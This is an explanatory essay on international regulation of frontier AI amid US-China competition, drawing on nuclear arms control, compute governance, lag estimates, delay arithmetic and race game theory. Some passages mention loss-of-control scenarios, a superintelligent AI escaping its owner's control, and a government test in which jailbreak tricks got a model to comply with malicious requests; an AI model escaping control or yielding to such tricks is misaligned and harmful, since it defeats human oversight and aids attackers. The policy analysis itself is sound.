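# Can AI Development Be Regulated Internationally While Rival States Race? The Nuclear Arms Control Precedent

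## What would it mean to regulate AI internationally?

International regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that several states accept the same rules on how companies and governments build, use or transfer AI. Most AI law today is national or, in the European Union, regional. A government can bind developers in its own territory and, to some degree, those that sell there, but it has little control over what a rival country's companies do at home. The most capable developers are in two rival countries, the United States and China.

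People who think about AI agreements tend to start with the best-known case of rivals limiting a dangerous technology together. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades but still signed treaties that capped some of their nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found nuclear models especially common in proposals about global catastrophe and international security. Many critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy.

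### Frontier AI and the companies behind it

The argument is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, from writing software to summarizing a contract, while a narrow system does only one, such as playing chess or ranking search results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, uses "frontier AI" in much the same sense.

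Frontier AI is hard to define in a rule because the frontier keeps moving. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by mostly Chinese experts, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no threshold for size or computing power. That definition suits the technology, but inspectors need a quantity they can measure.

Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index. American developers produced 59 notable models that year and Chinese developers 35. The leading American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. The research group Epoch AI counts DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba among the most notable Chinese companies. The American companies are ahead, though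 people disagree about how far.

Governments regulate AI companies, buy their products for ministries and armed forces, and pay for research and testing. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into a package that includes tests of frontier AI and AI-powered cyber defenses, as the Prime Minister's Office noted in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But governments mostly do not build frontier models themselves, whereas they designed, owned and guarded nuclear weapons. Two states that signed an AI agreement would therefore be making promises about how private companies behave, and each would have to keep those promises through its domestic law.

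Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) describes a growing number of "sovereign AI" strategies, in which governments invest in their own infrastructure, data, talent and models. For now, though, only a few countries develop advanced models, so an agreement between the United States and China alone would already cover most frontier development.

### Why rules reach for compute

An AI developer needs data, technical know-how and compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations or in chips. Data and know-how are hard to police because both can be emailed across borders. Chips are physical objects, and a frontier model needs enormous numbers of them.

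Most of the demand comes from how developers make these models. In pre-training, the first stage and the one that uses the most computing power, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Bengio and colleagues write that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

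Very few firms can supply such chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and chips designed by the American company Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of that capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself.

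A rule about compute can therefore work through a small number of firms and governments. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory onward and relying less on searching for secret data centers. They reason that a hidden data center may be hard to find and that many small ones can train a model together over a network, whereas the chip supply chain has few points to watch. Hatz finds the same logic in proposals that borrow from nuclear policy, which treat chips as the equivalent of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear bomb needs.

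Compute is the easiest input to control, but controlling it is still hard. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Chinese companies are also learning to manage without American chips. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan, best known for food delivery, had announced a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained entirely on Chinese-made processors. But production volume is still a problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

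Deciding what to count is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after pre-training and from giving models more computing time to answer questions. A cap on the size of a single pre-training run could miss much of that progress. A cap on the total number of chips would catch more of it but would also restrict a great deal of harmless use.

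### What a rule could govern

People who call for international rules on AI may have quite different rules in mind, and a state could accept one kind while refusing the others.

Some rules would govern how powerful models are developed, by limiting the size of training runs or by requiring a model to pass tests before its developer goes further. The usual example is a threshold on training compute. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer. For an international version, governments would have to agree on the threshold, and a strict version would ban training runs above it.

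A separate set of rules could restrict how armed forces use AI without limiting what developers build, for instance by requiring that a human make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Such rules come closest to arms control in the ordinary sense, which means agreed limits between rivals on weapons or military activities, with or without disarmament. Civilian bodies often avoid the subject. The World Internet Conference, for example, calls military AI an important part of safety governance but does not address it.

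Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so a foreign inspector would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Their paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on the race to build AI that equals or surpasses people at most valuable tasks.

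Regulation could also mean nonproliferation, which is keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or to private groups. For AI, this covers chip exports, the theft of model weights, and some developers' decision to publish their weights, which nobody can reverse once others have downloaded them. Rivals can share an interest in nonproliferation even while they refuse every limit on themselves. James Fearon, another contributor to the same collection, thinks advanced AI threatens national security mainly by putting biological, chemical and radiological weapons within reach of individuals and small groups, and neither Washington nor Beijing gains from that. But a state can also use such controls against its rival. The United States introduced restrictions on chip exports to China in October 2022, and China never agreed to them.

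### A ladder of measures

States can bind themselves loosely or tightly to a rule on any subject. The table lists the kinds of measures from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What the states undertake | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | They declare a common principle | Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| Confidence-building measure | They exchange information or keep a line open | Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 |
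| Common safety standard | They hold their own operators to the same safety rules | Parties to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety accept basic duties for civilian power plants |
| Verified limit | They cap or ban something and let the other side check | The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, under mutual inspection |
| International body with powers | They let an outside institution inspect or decide | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons |

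A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or notice of incidents, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Rivals need little trust to accept one because neither gives anything up. A common safety standard is more burdensome because tests and safeguards take time and money, but each state still polices its own companies.

Agreements demand much more of states once they limit a capability. A state that keeps to a limit while its rival secretly breaks it may end up worse off than with no agreement at all. Serious limits therefore usually come with verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Verification does not have to be perfect. Scher and Thiergart describe it as a way to give one party greater confidence in the other, typically by detecting violations. Some of their methods are as simple as having inspectors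 visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras.

International bodies vary widely in strength. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections, while the Baruch Plan, which the United States put before the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international organization control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Hatz notes that some scholars now want to revive international control for emerging technologies, though they recognize that it would require states to give up considerable sovereignty.

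A measure can also be strict but narrow. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed unusually intrusive inspections but covered only one class of weapon. An AI agreement could likewise closely verify one part of AI development and leave most of the field unregulated.

### Losing to a rival, losing control

Governments considering any of these measures have two conflicting concerns. The first is losing to a rival. If advanced AI brings large military and economic advantages, the state that develops it second may be at the mercy of the first, so a rule that slows a state's own developers seems to help its rival.

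The other is losing control, either of the technology itself or of a crisis. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In a crisis, a government may fear that it and a rival will misread each other and end up in a conflict that neither wanted. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that this can happen even if the feared technology doesn't work, because leaders who believe that a rival is about to gain a decisive capability may attack first.

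A government worried most about being beaten by a rival will want to move fast and keep its work secret, while one worried most about keeping control of AI will want time for testing and some view of what its rival is doing. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the damage will grow as models become more capable. Sarah Kreps takes the less common view that a faster and more transparent race might be safer, because the dangerous time is the long, uncertain stretch before advanced AI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has. Her argument depends on transparency at least as much as on speed, and the volume's editors raise the possibility that competitive pressure makes openness less likely.

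Both concerns were visible in late 2026. After a September summit between the US and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, analysts told ABC News that AI posed a shared risk for the two countries but that competition loomed (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). The White House had just announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

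Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On November 30 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, said current safety methods have "significant limitations," The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact." According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would ask developers to be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. The compact would be a shared statement with the beginnings of a common safety standard, but it would not limit what anyone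 may build.

Even these modest measures need groundwork that most governments have not done. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. A government that does not collect such reports from its own companies has little information to share over a hotline.

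## Does strict national regulation hand the lead to a rival?

Unilateral regulation means that a state limits its own AI developers without waiting for an agreement with its rivals. The usual objection is that only one side then slows down, so the other takes the lead.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Trump answered the next day that he worried about ceding America's edge over China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters (*While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). A day later he called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy," according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026).

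House Speaker Mike Johnson predicted on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium and a transnational AI agency, and said companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was milder, saying that AI laboratories should answer for what they create but that it was also important to stay ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Bessent's remarks and Amodei's admission to CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his own proposal was what to do if China kept going.

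### The argument and its premises

Politicians mostly say only that strict regulation would hand China the lead. The fuller argument starts from the fact that American law does not reach Chinese laboratories, which are only months behind. If Congress slows American developers, the best models will soon come from China, which will be the first to use whatever military and economic advantages they bring. The world may not even get safer AI in return, because Chinese developers take fewer precautions.

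Some evidence supports that last step. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it has an interest in the comparison. A more recent government test was less lopsided. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that tests AI models, found that the Beijing company's model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But the model never refused to help build working exploits when the request looked like an ordinary technical task, and it answered sensitive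 biology questions more often than American models did.

The argument needs four premises: rules slow developers down, China does not slow down as well, the lost months matter, and no other policy can make up for them. All four depend on how many months ahead the United States is.

### How large is the American lead?

Analysts usually express the lead as a capability lag, the time by which one country's best models trail another's. The best-known measurement comes from Epoch AI and uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical model estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones, then finds the capability score that best explains each AI model's results. An AI model therefore gets more credit for doing well on hard benchmarks, and it can be scored without results from every benchmark.

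Epoch AI converts scores to months by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and finding how long ago the leading American score was last at or below that level. Scores within one point count as equal. The average lag across every day since 2023 is seven months. The shortest lag was four months and the longest was 14, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

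Newer estimates of the lag fall above and below seven months. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well overall as an American model from December, a lag of six months, and in hacking it matched a model from February. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged an average of four months behind closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. That gap is a fair stand-in for China's because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

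On July 16, the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model that beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the result with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

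Broader tests do not support this. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated Kimi K3's score on the Epoch index and put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks contained no serious mathematics and nothing on hacking or biology. British and American government testers found the model significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

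Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap in percent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, but a percentage gap depends heavily on the test. On a set of graduate-level science questions that strong models have nearly mastered, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

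All these figures compare a Chinese model with an older American one. For a government considering a halt, it would be more useful to know how long China needs to reach today's American frontier, which may take longer than these figures suggest. Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Based on the recent pace of Moonshot and Z.ai, scaling01 projected that one of them would match it after about nine months. Extending the trend for China as a whole gave 11 months. Release dates also understate the lead, because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February.

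Most of these estimates of the lag fall between four and nine months. In the latest forecast, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

### What a delay would cost

Suppose the lead is seven months and a new law requires a one-month government review before each release. If the developer keeps working on its next model during the review, the public gets every model a month late and the lead in released models shrinks from seven months to six. It then stays at six, because the delays do not accumulate. The review shortens the lead by at most a month, and possibly less, because Chinese developers also have to wait a month before they can study or copy the new model.

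The result changes if the developer must stop all work during the review. A company that releases three models a year would lose three months every year, and a seven-month lead would be gone in a little over two years.

Suppose the government halts development for six months. If China continues at its normal pace without copying American models, the American lead falls from seven months to one. But some Chinese progress comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If half of China's progress depends on copying the leader, and the leader stops producing anything new to copy, China advances only three months during the halt and the lead is still four months. The remaining lead is L − h(1 − c), where L is the starting lead, h is the length of the halt and c is the share of the rival's progress that comes from copying.

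| Starting lead | After a one-month review, with development continuing | After a six-month halt, if the rival copies nothing | After a six-month halt, if half the rival's progress is copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | Rival ahead by 2 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 9 months | 8 months | 3 months | 6 months |

The column on copying is optimistic. A rival seven months behind still has plenty to copy when the leader stops, because it has not yet matched the models already on the market. Its progress would slow only gradually as it caught up. With a seven-month lead and a copying share of one half, a six-month halt would therefore probably leave a lead of one to four months.

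Nobody knows how much of Chinese laboratories' progress comes from copying. Anthropic says it has traced large-scale distillation to Chinese laboratories, and scaling01 accepts that some of their gains come from it but calls the extent unknown. Since the autumn of 2025, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on one popular index. Copying could explain this, but it could also be because methods are easier to follow once someone else has found them, or because the laboratories train for well-known tests.

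### What existing rules have done

Chinese AI companies are catching up under binding rules, which is evidence against a simple version of the argument that strict regulation hands the lead to a rival. Beijing introduced a major set of AI rules in 2021. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers the public a service that could sway public opinion. Chinese developers have still cut the lag well below the 14 months of May 2024, though they might have moved faster without the rules.

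These rules largely govern content, which must uphold "core socialist values," and place few limits on capability. They exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory can train as large a model as its chips allow. China's example therefore suggests that a country can review models before release and still compete, but it gives no reason to think that Beijing would match an American halt.

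Chinese officials have publicly supported more regulation. Xi called for strong oversight at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and in September China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, asked for a global framework based on consensus, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). Neither offered to slow down. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) said China and the United States were racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about them. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told Qi that "no company will actually slow down."

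Europe was behind in AI before the EU's AI Act took effect, so its lag is weaker evidence against regulation than it first appears. The EU has the most comprehensive AI law and no company at the frontier, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025. In May of that year, the French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3, which scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, when OpenAI's o3 already stood at about 147. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap amounts to roughly ten months of progress. Investors may have anticipated the law, since the EU adopted it in 2024, but scaling01 offers the simpler explanation that Europe has the money and talent to compete and has shown little interest in doing so. The Act also applies to American companies that sell in Europe, so they do not escape its rules when they compete with European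 companies there.

Fear of falling behind changed the European law. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the law. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. The main duties for frontier developers stayed on schedule, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those developers.

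In regulatory competition, states loosen or delay rules to keep their companies from losing ground to foreign ones. This may have happened in China. The April 2023 draft of its generative AI rules would have made companies guarantee that their training data were accurate. The final text, published while Chinese companies were trying to match ChatGPT, requires only that they take effective steps to improve the data. Anthropic warns that a close race could make governments reluctant to regulate at all. The belief that rules help a rival can therefore weaken rules in several countries at once, whether or not it is correct.

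The American record is short. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, released Mythos Preview three months later. One release proves little, but such disclosure rules evidently do not stop a company from advancing.

The Trump administration itself intervened much more harshly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system.

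Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days. That is serious for a company with paying customers, but it is shorter than the one-month review in the example, and a company can keep training its next model in the meantime. When Kimi K3 appeared two weeks after the models returned, it was still behind. But scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were by then holding back their strongest models because they could not tell what the government would allow. If so, uncertainty about the rules may have delayed releases longer than the withdrawal did. A fixed review period would at least let developers plan.

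### Do the lost months matter?

AI is improving so quickly that a lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead of its rival can complete tasks more than three times as long, and a model one month ahead can complete tasks about a fifth longer.

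Some of these differences have obvious military uses. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. An attacker could have used the same model to look for bugs to exploit. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. Even a short lead is valuable in cybersecurity because defenders need time to repair their systems.

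It is harder to say whether a lost month does lasting damage. Trump's phrase "whoever wins" implies that the contest will end. Anthropic also wants America to stay ahead, but it rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. In such a contest, a country that gives up a month is somewhat weaker while its lead is smaller, but it can try to win the month back. But Anthropic also expects AI to do more and more of the research that improves AI. The leader's advantage could then grow by itself, and a month lost early would do more damage than one lost later. The case against delay is strongest for people who expect this acceleration soon, though they also tend to worry most about losing control of AI, which is a reason to accept delay.

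*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win the AI race not only by building the best model first but also by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. China already leads in open-weight models, and its Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months. Amodei wants inspections before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw open weights, so Leavy concludes that such rules would leave that market to China. This is a good objection, and the lead-time arithmetic does not answer it. If the United States banned its own open-weight models, it could lose influence abroad even if its closed models stayed seven months ahead. Lawmakers could avoid some of that loss by applying such rules only to the most dangerous models.

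### Protecting a lead instead of running faster

Some people argue that regulation could instead help the United States stay ahead. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says China relies on distillation because it lacks computing power; he estimates it has about a tenth as much as the United States. The analysis that quotes him compares the United States to a speedboat pulling a water skier, who has to slow down if the boat does.

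The water skier comparison exaggerates how much the rival depends on the leader. A skier can't overtake the boat, but Kimi K3 beat every American model in at least one kind of coding, and a distilled model can also improve through its developer's own research. The comparison does draw attention to rules that would make copying harder. A government could require developers to guard their model weights against theft, check who their large customers are, and cut off accounts that seem to be harvesting answers to train another model. These rules would slow the rival more than the leader. They might also help stop a distiller blocked by one American company from turning to another, which individual companies can't prevent on their own.

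Export controls are meant to do the same with hardware. The American restrictions on chip sales to China also cover the machines that make advanced chips. Chinese factories struggle to produce the best chips in quantity without machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and they cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will fall even further behind Nvidia in 2027, producing 2% as much computing power. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said getting American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect.

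Anthropic estimates that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the remaining loopholes in chip controls and stopped distillation. With a 12-month lead, it could halt development for six months and still be six months ahead of a rival that copied nothing. Controls can therefore provide time for safety work, which contradicts the premise that no other policy can make up for a delay.

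That estimate warrants caution, partly because Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. Smuggling and Chinese-made chips weaken the controls. Critics expect the chip shortage to push Chinese laboratories toward more efficient methods, though Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes many experiments, which also require chips. Four years of controls have not produced a lasting 12-month lead. The lead reached 14 months in May 2024 but has since fallen well below a year, although it might be even shorter without the controls.

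The controls also make diplomacy harder. The Chinese experts in Qi's article see both the American calls for a slowdown and the American refusals to slow down as ways to contain China. They had grounds for that reading, because Amodei's proposal combined a slower pace with tighter chip controls. If China expects the controls to last whatever it does, it has little reason to join a slowdown, so chip supply may not work as the bargaining lever some people see in it. The extra time the controls give the leader improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety work, which competing American companies may not do unless a law requires it.

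### Which rules the argument applies to

Johnson spoke of a moratorium, and Trump spoke of slowing down. Many of the measures legislators consider are milder, and the objection that regulation hands the lead to a rival is weaker against them.

Testing rules delay a developer by weeks if development continues during the tests. American laboratories already test their models more thoroughly than Chinese laboratories do, and scaling01 thinks this could make the true American lead about a month longer than the measured one. Because a law would make some of this existing testing compulsory, it would delay developers by less than the testing period it requires. The danger is that a government with too few testers takes six months to review a model. That would delay releases as long as the halt in the example, although the developer could keep training.

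Liability rules, which make a developer pay for harm its models cause, cost money more than time. They could still delay a release if the company is unsure how much it might owe, and they burden open-weight developers more, because those developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Such rules are compatible with Bessent's wish to hold laboratories accountable. Security rules take engineering effort and may slow researchers by restricting their access, but they protect the lead that Trump and Johnson want to keep.

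A ceiling on training compute would put the American lead at risk if only the United States adopted it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models below the ceiling. But the United States would give up its largest advantage, which is compute. China has far less, and the ceiling would give it time to build up to the American limit and then possibly go past it. A total halt is even worse for a country that adopts it alone. In the example, the leading country would lose its lead if it halted for more than seven months and the rival copied nothing. A government that wants to stop for longer than its lead allows has to hold its rival back or persuade it to stop as well.

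## Why do rivals race when both would be safer going slower?

Persuading a rival to stop is hard even when both sides think a slower pace would be safer. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI that automates AI research. They warned that capabilities may soon grow faster than people can understand or control, and that "each company—and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, which does not ask anyone to pause now.

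This description serves the signatories' interests, because it blames their haste on competition. The best-known of them work for American companies, so the letter is weak evidence of what Chinese developers think. But it does show that many of the people who set the pace of AI development want the option of slowing down but believe they can't do so alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two main explanations for this, and they lead to different advice.

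### Two simple games

The table shows two games in which two states each decide once whether to race or go slow, without knowing the other's decision. The numbers are invented and show how good each result is for each state. Higher numbers are better.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slow | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races while the other goes slow | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |
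| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival goes slow gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by going slow. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 1 by going slow. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by going slow. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will go slow still does better by racing. The states need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

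In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Here, both states do best if both go slow, and a state races only if it expects its rival to race. Suppose a state thinks its rival will go slow with probability p. Its average payoff is then 4p + 1(1 − p) from going slow and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so going slow is at least as good if p is 1/2 or more. Two governments that would both prefer to go slow can therefore end up racing because each thinks the other probably will.

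People who favor racing often assume that the first state to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, will gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that assumption and argues that it makes the race a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best if both cooperate. If the advantage is decisive, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and whoever commanded it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. These dangers make winning worth much less than it seems, so both states would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

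Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to a sudden leap in military power. They accept that rivals could keep up with a gradual advance, and they do not say that all competition over AI is a stag hunt. Today's frontier AI brings its military and economic benefits gradually, so the prisoner's dilemma may fit it better. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues for that reading, measuring a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure immediately, while the danger from badly controlled AI lies in the future.

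### Fear of losing control changes the game

Suppose racing could lead to a loss of control that hurts both states equally, and that the expected damage is d whether one state races or both do. Every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma where at least one state races then falls by d. If its rival goes slow, a state gets 4 − d by racing and 3 by going slow, so it prefers to go slow when d is more than 1. If its rival races, the damage is the same either way, and racing is still one point better. With d above 1, the game is therefore a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by going slow if the chance that its rival does too is more than 1/d, which is 50% if d is 2 and 10% if d is 10.

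*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds the same switch in a fuller model. In the model, one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The country that develops it first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B).

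The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than the shared damage, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain is worth 2 points, so a country would match a cautious rival's pace only if it expected racing to cause more than 2 points of damage.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if catastrophe is likely enough, racing against a rival that has paused is worse than pausing too. The post compares W, the value of winning, with D, the harm of a catastrophe, and assigns zero to the outcome in which neither side builds superintelligence. Racing is then the worse choice when the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to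 the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Anyone who agrees with them, and who thinks human extinction is over nine times as bad as victory is good, should prefer a mutual halt to racing while the rival pauses.

A commenter on the post pointed out that some leaders may value victory more highly because they expect superintelligence to save them from aging and death.

The choice depends on what leaders believe about the danger. A president who calls the warnings a "sick conspiracy" presumably puts the expected damage near zero, and for him the game is at best a prisoner's dilemma. He may even prefer that both sides race rather than both go slow. Game theorists call this deadlock, and it leaves nothing to negotiate.

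Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning. If both think it would be fairly minor, they race. If they think it would be worse, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, and if they think it would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In an uneven case, the leading state pauses for fear of catastrophe while the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. Trump and Johnson expect China to do this if America slows down. Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is becoming more plausible and cite open letters and opinion polls that show growing concern, but these are weak evidence of how Trump or Xi weighs the risk.

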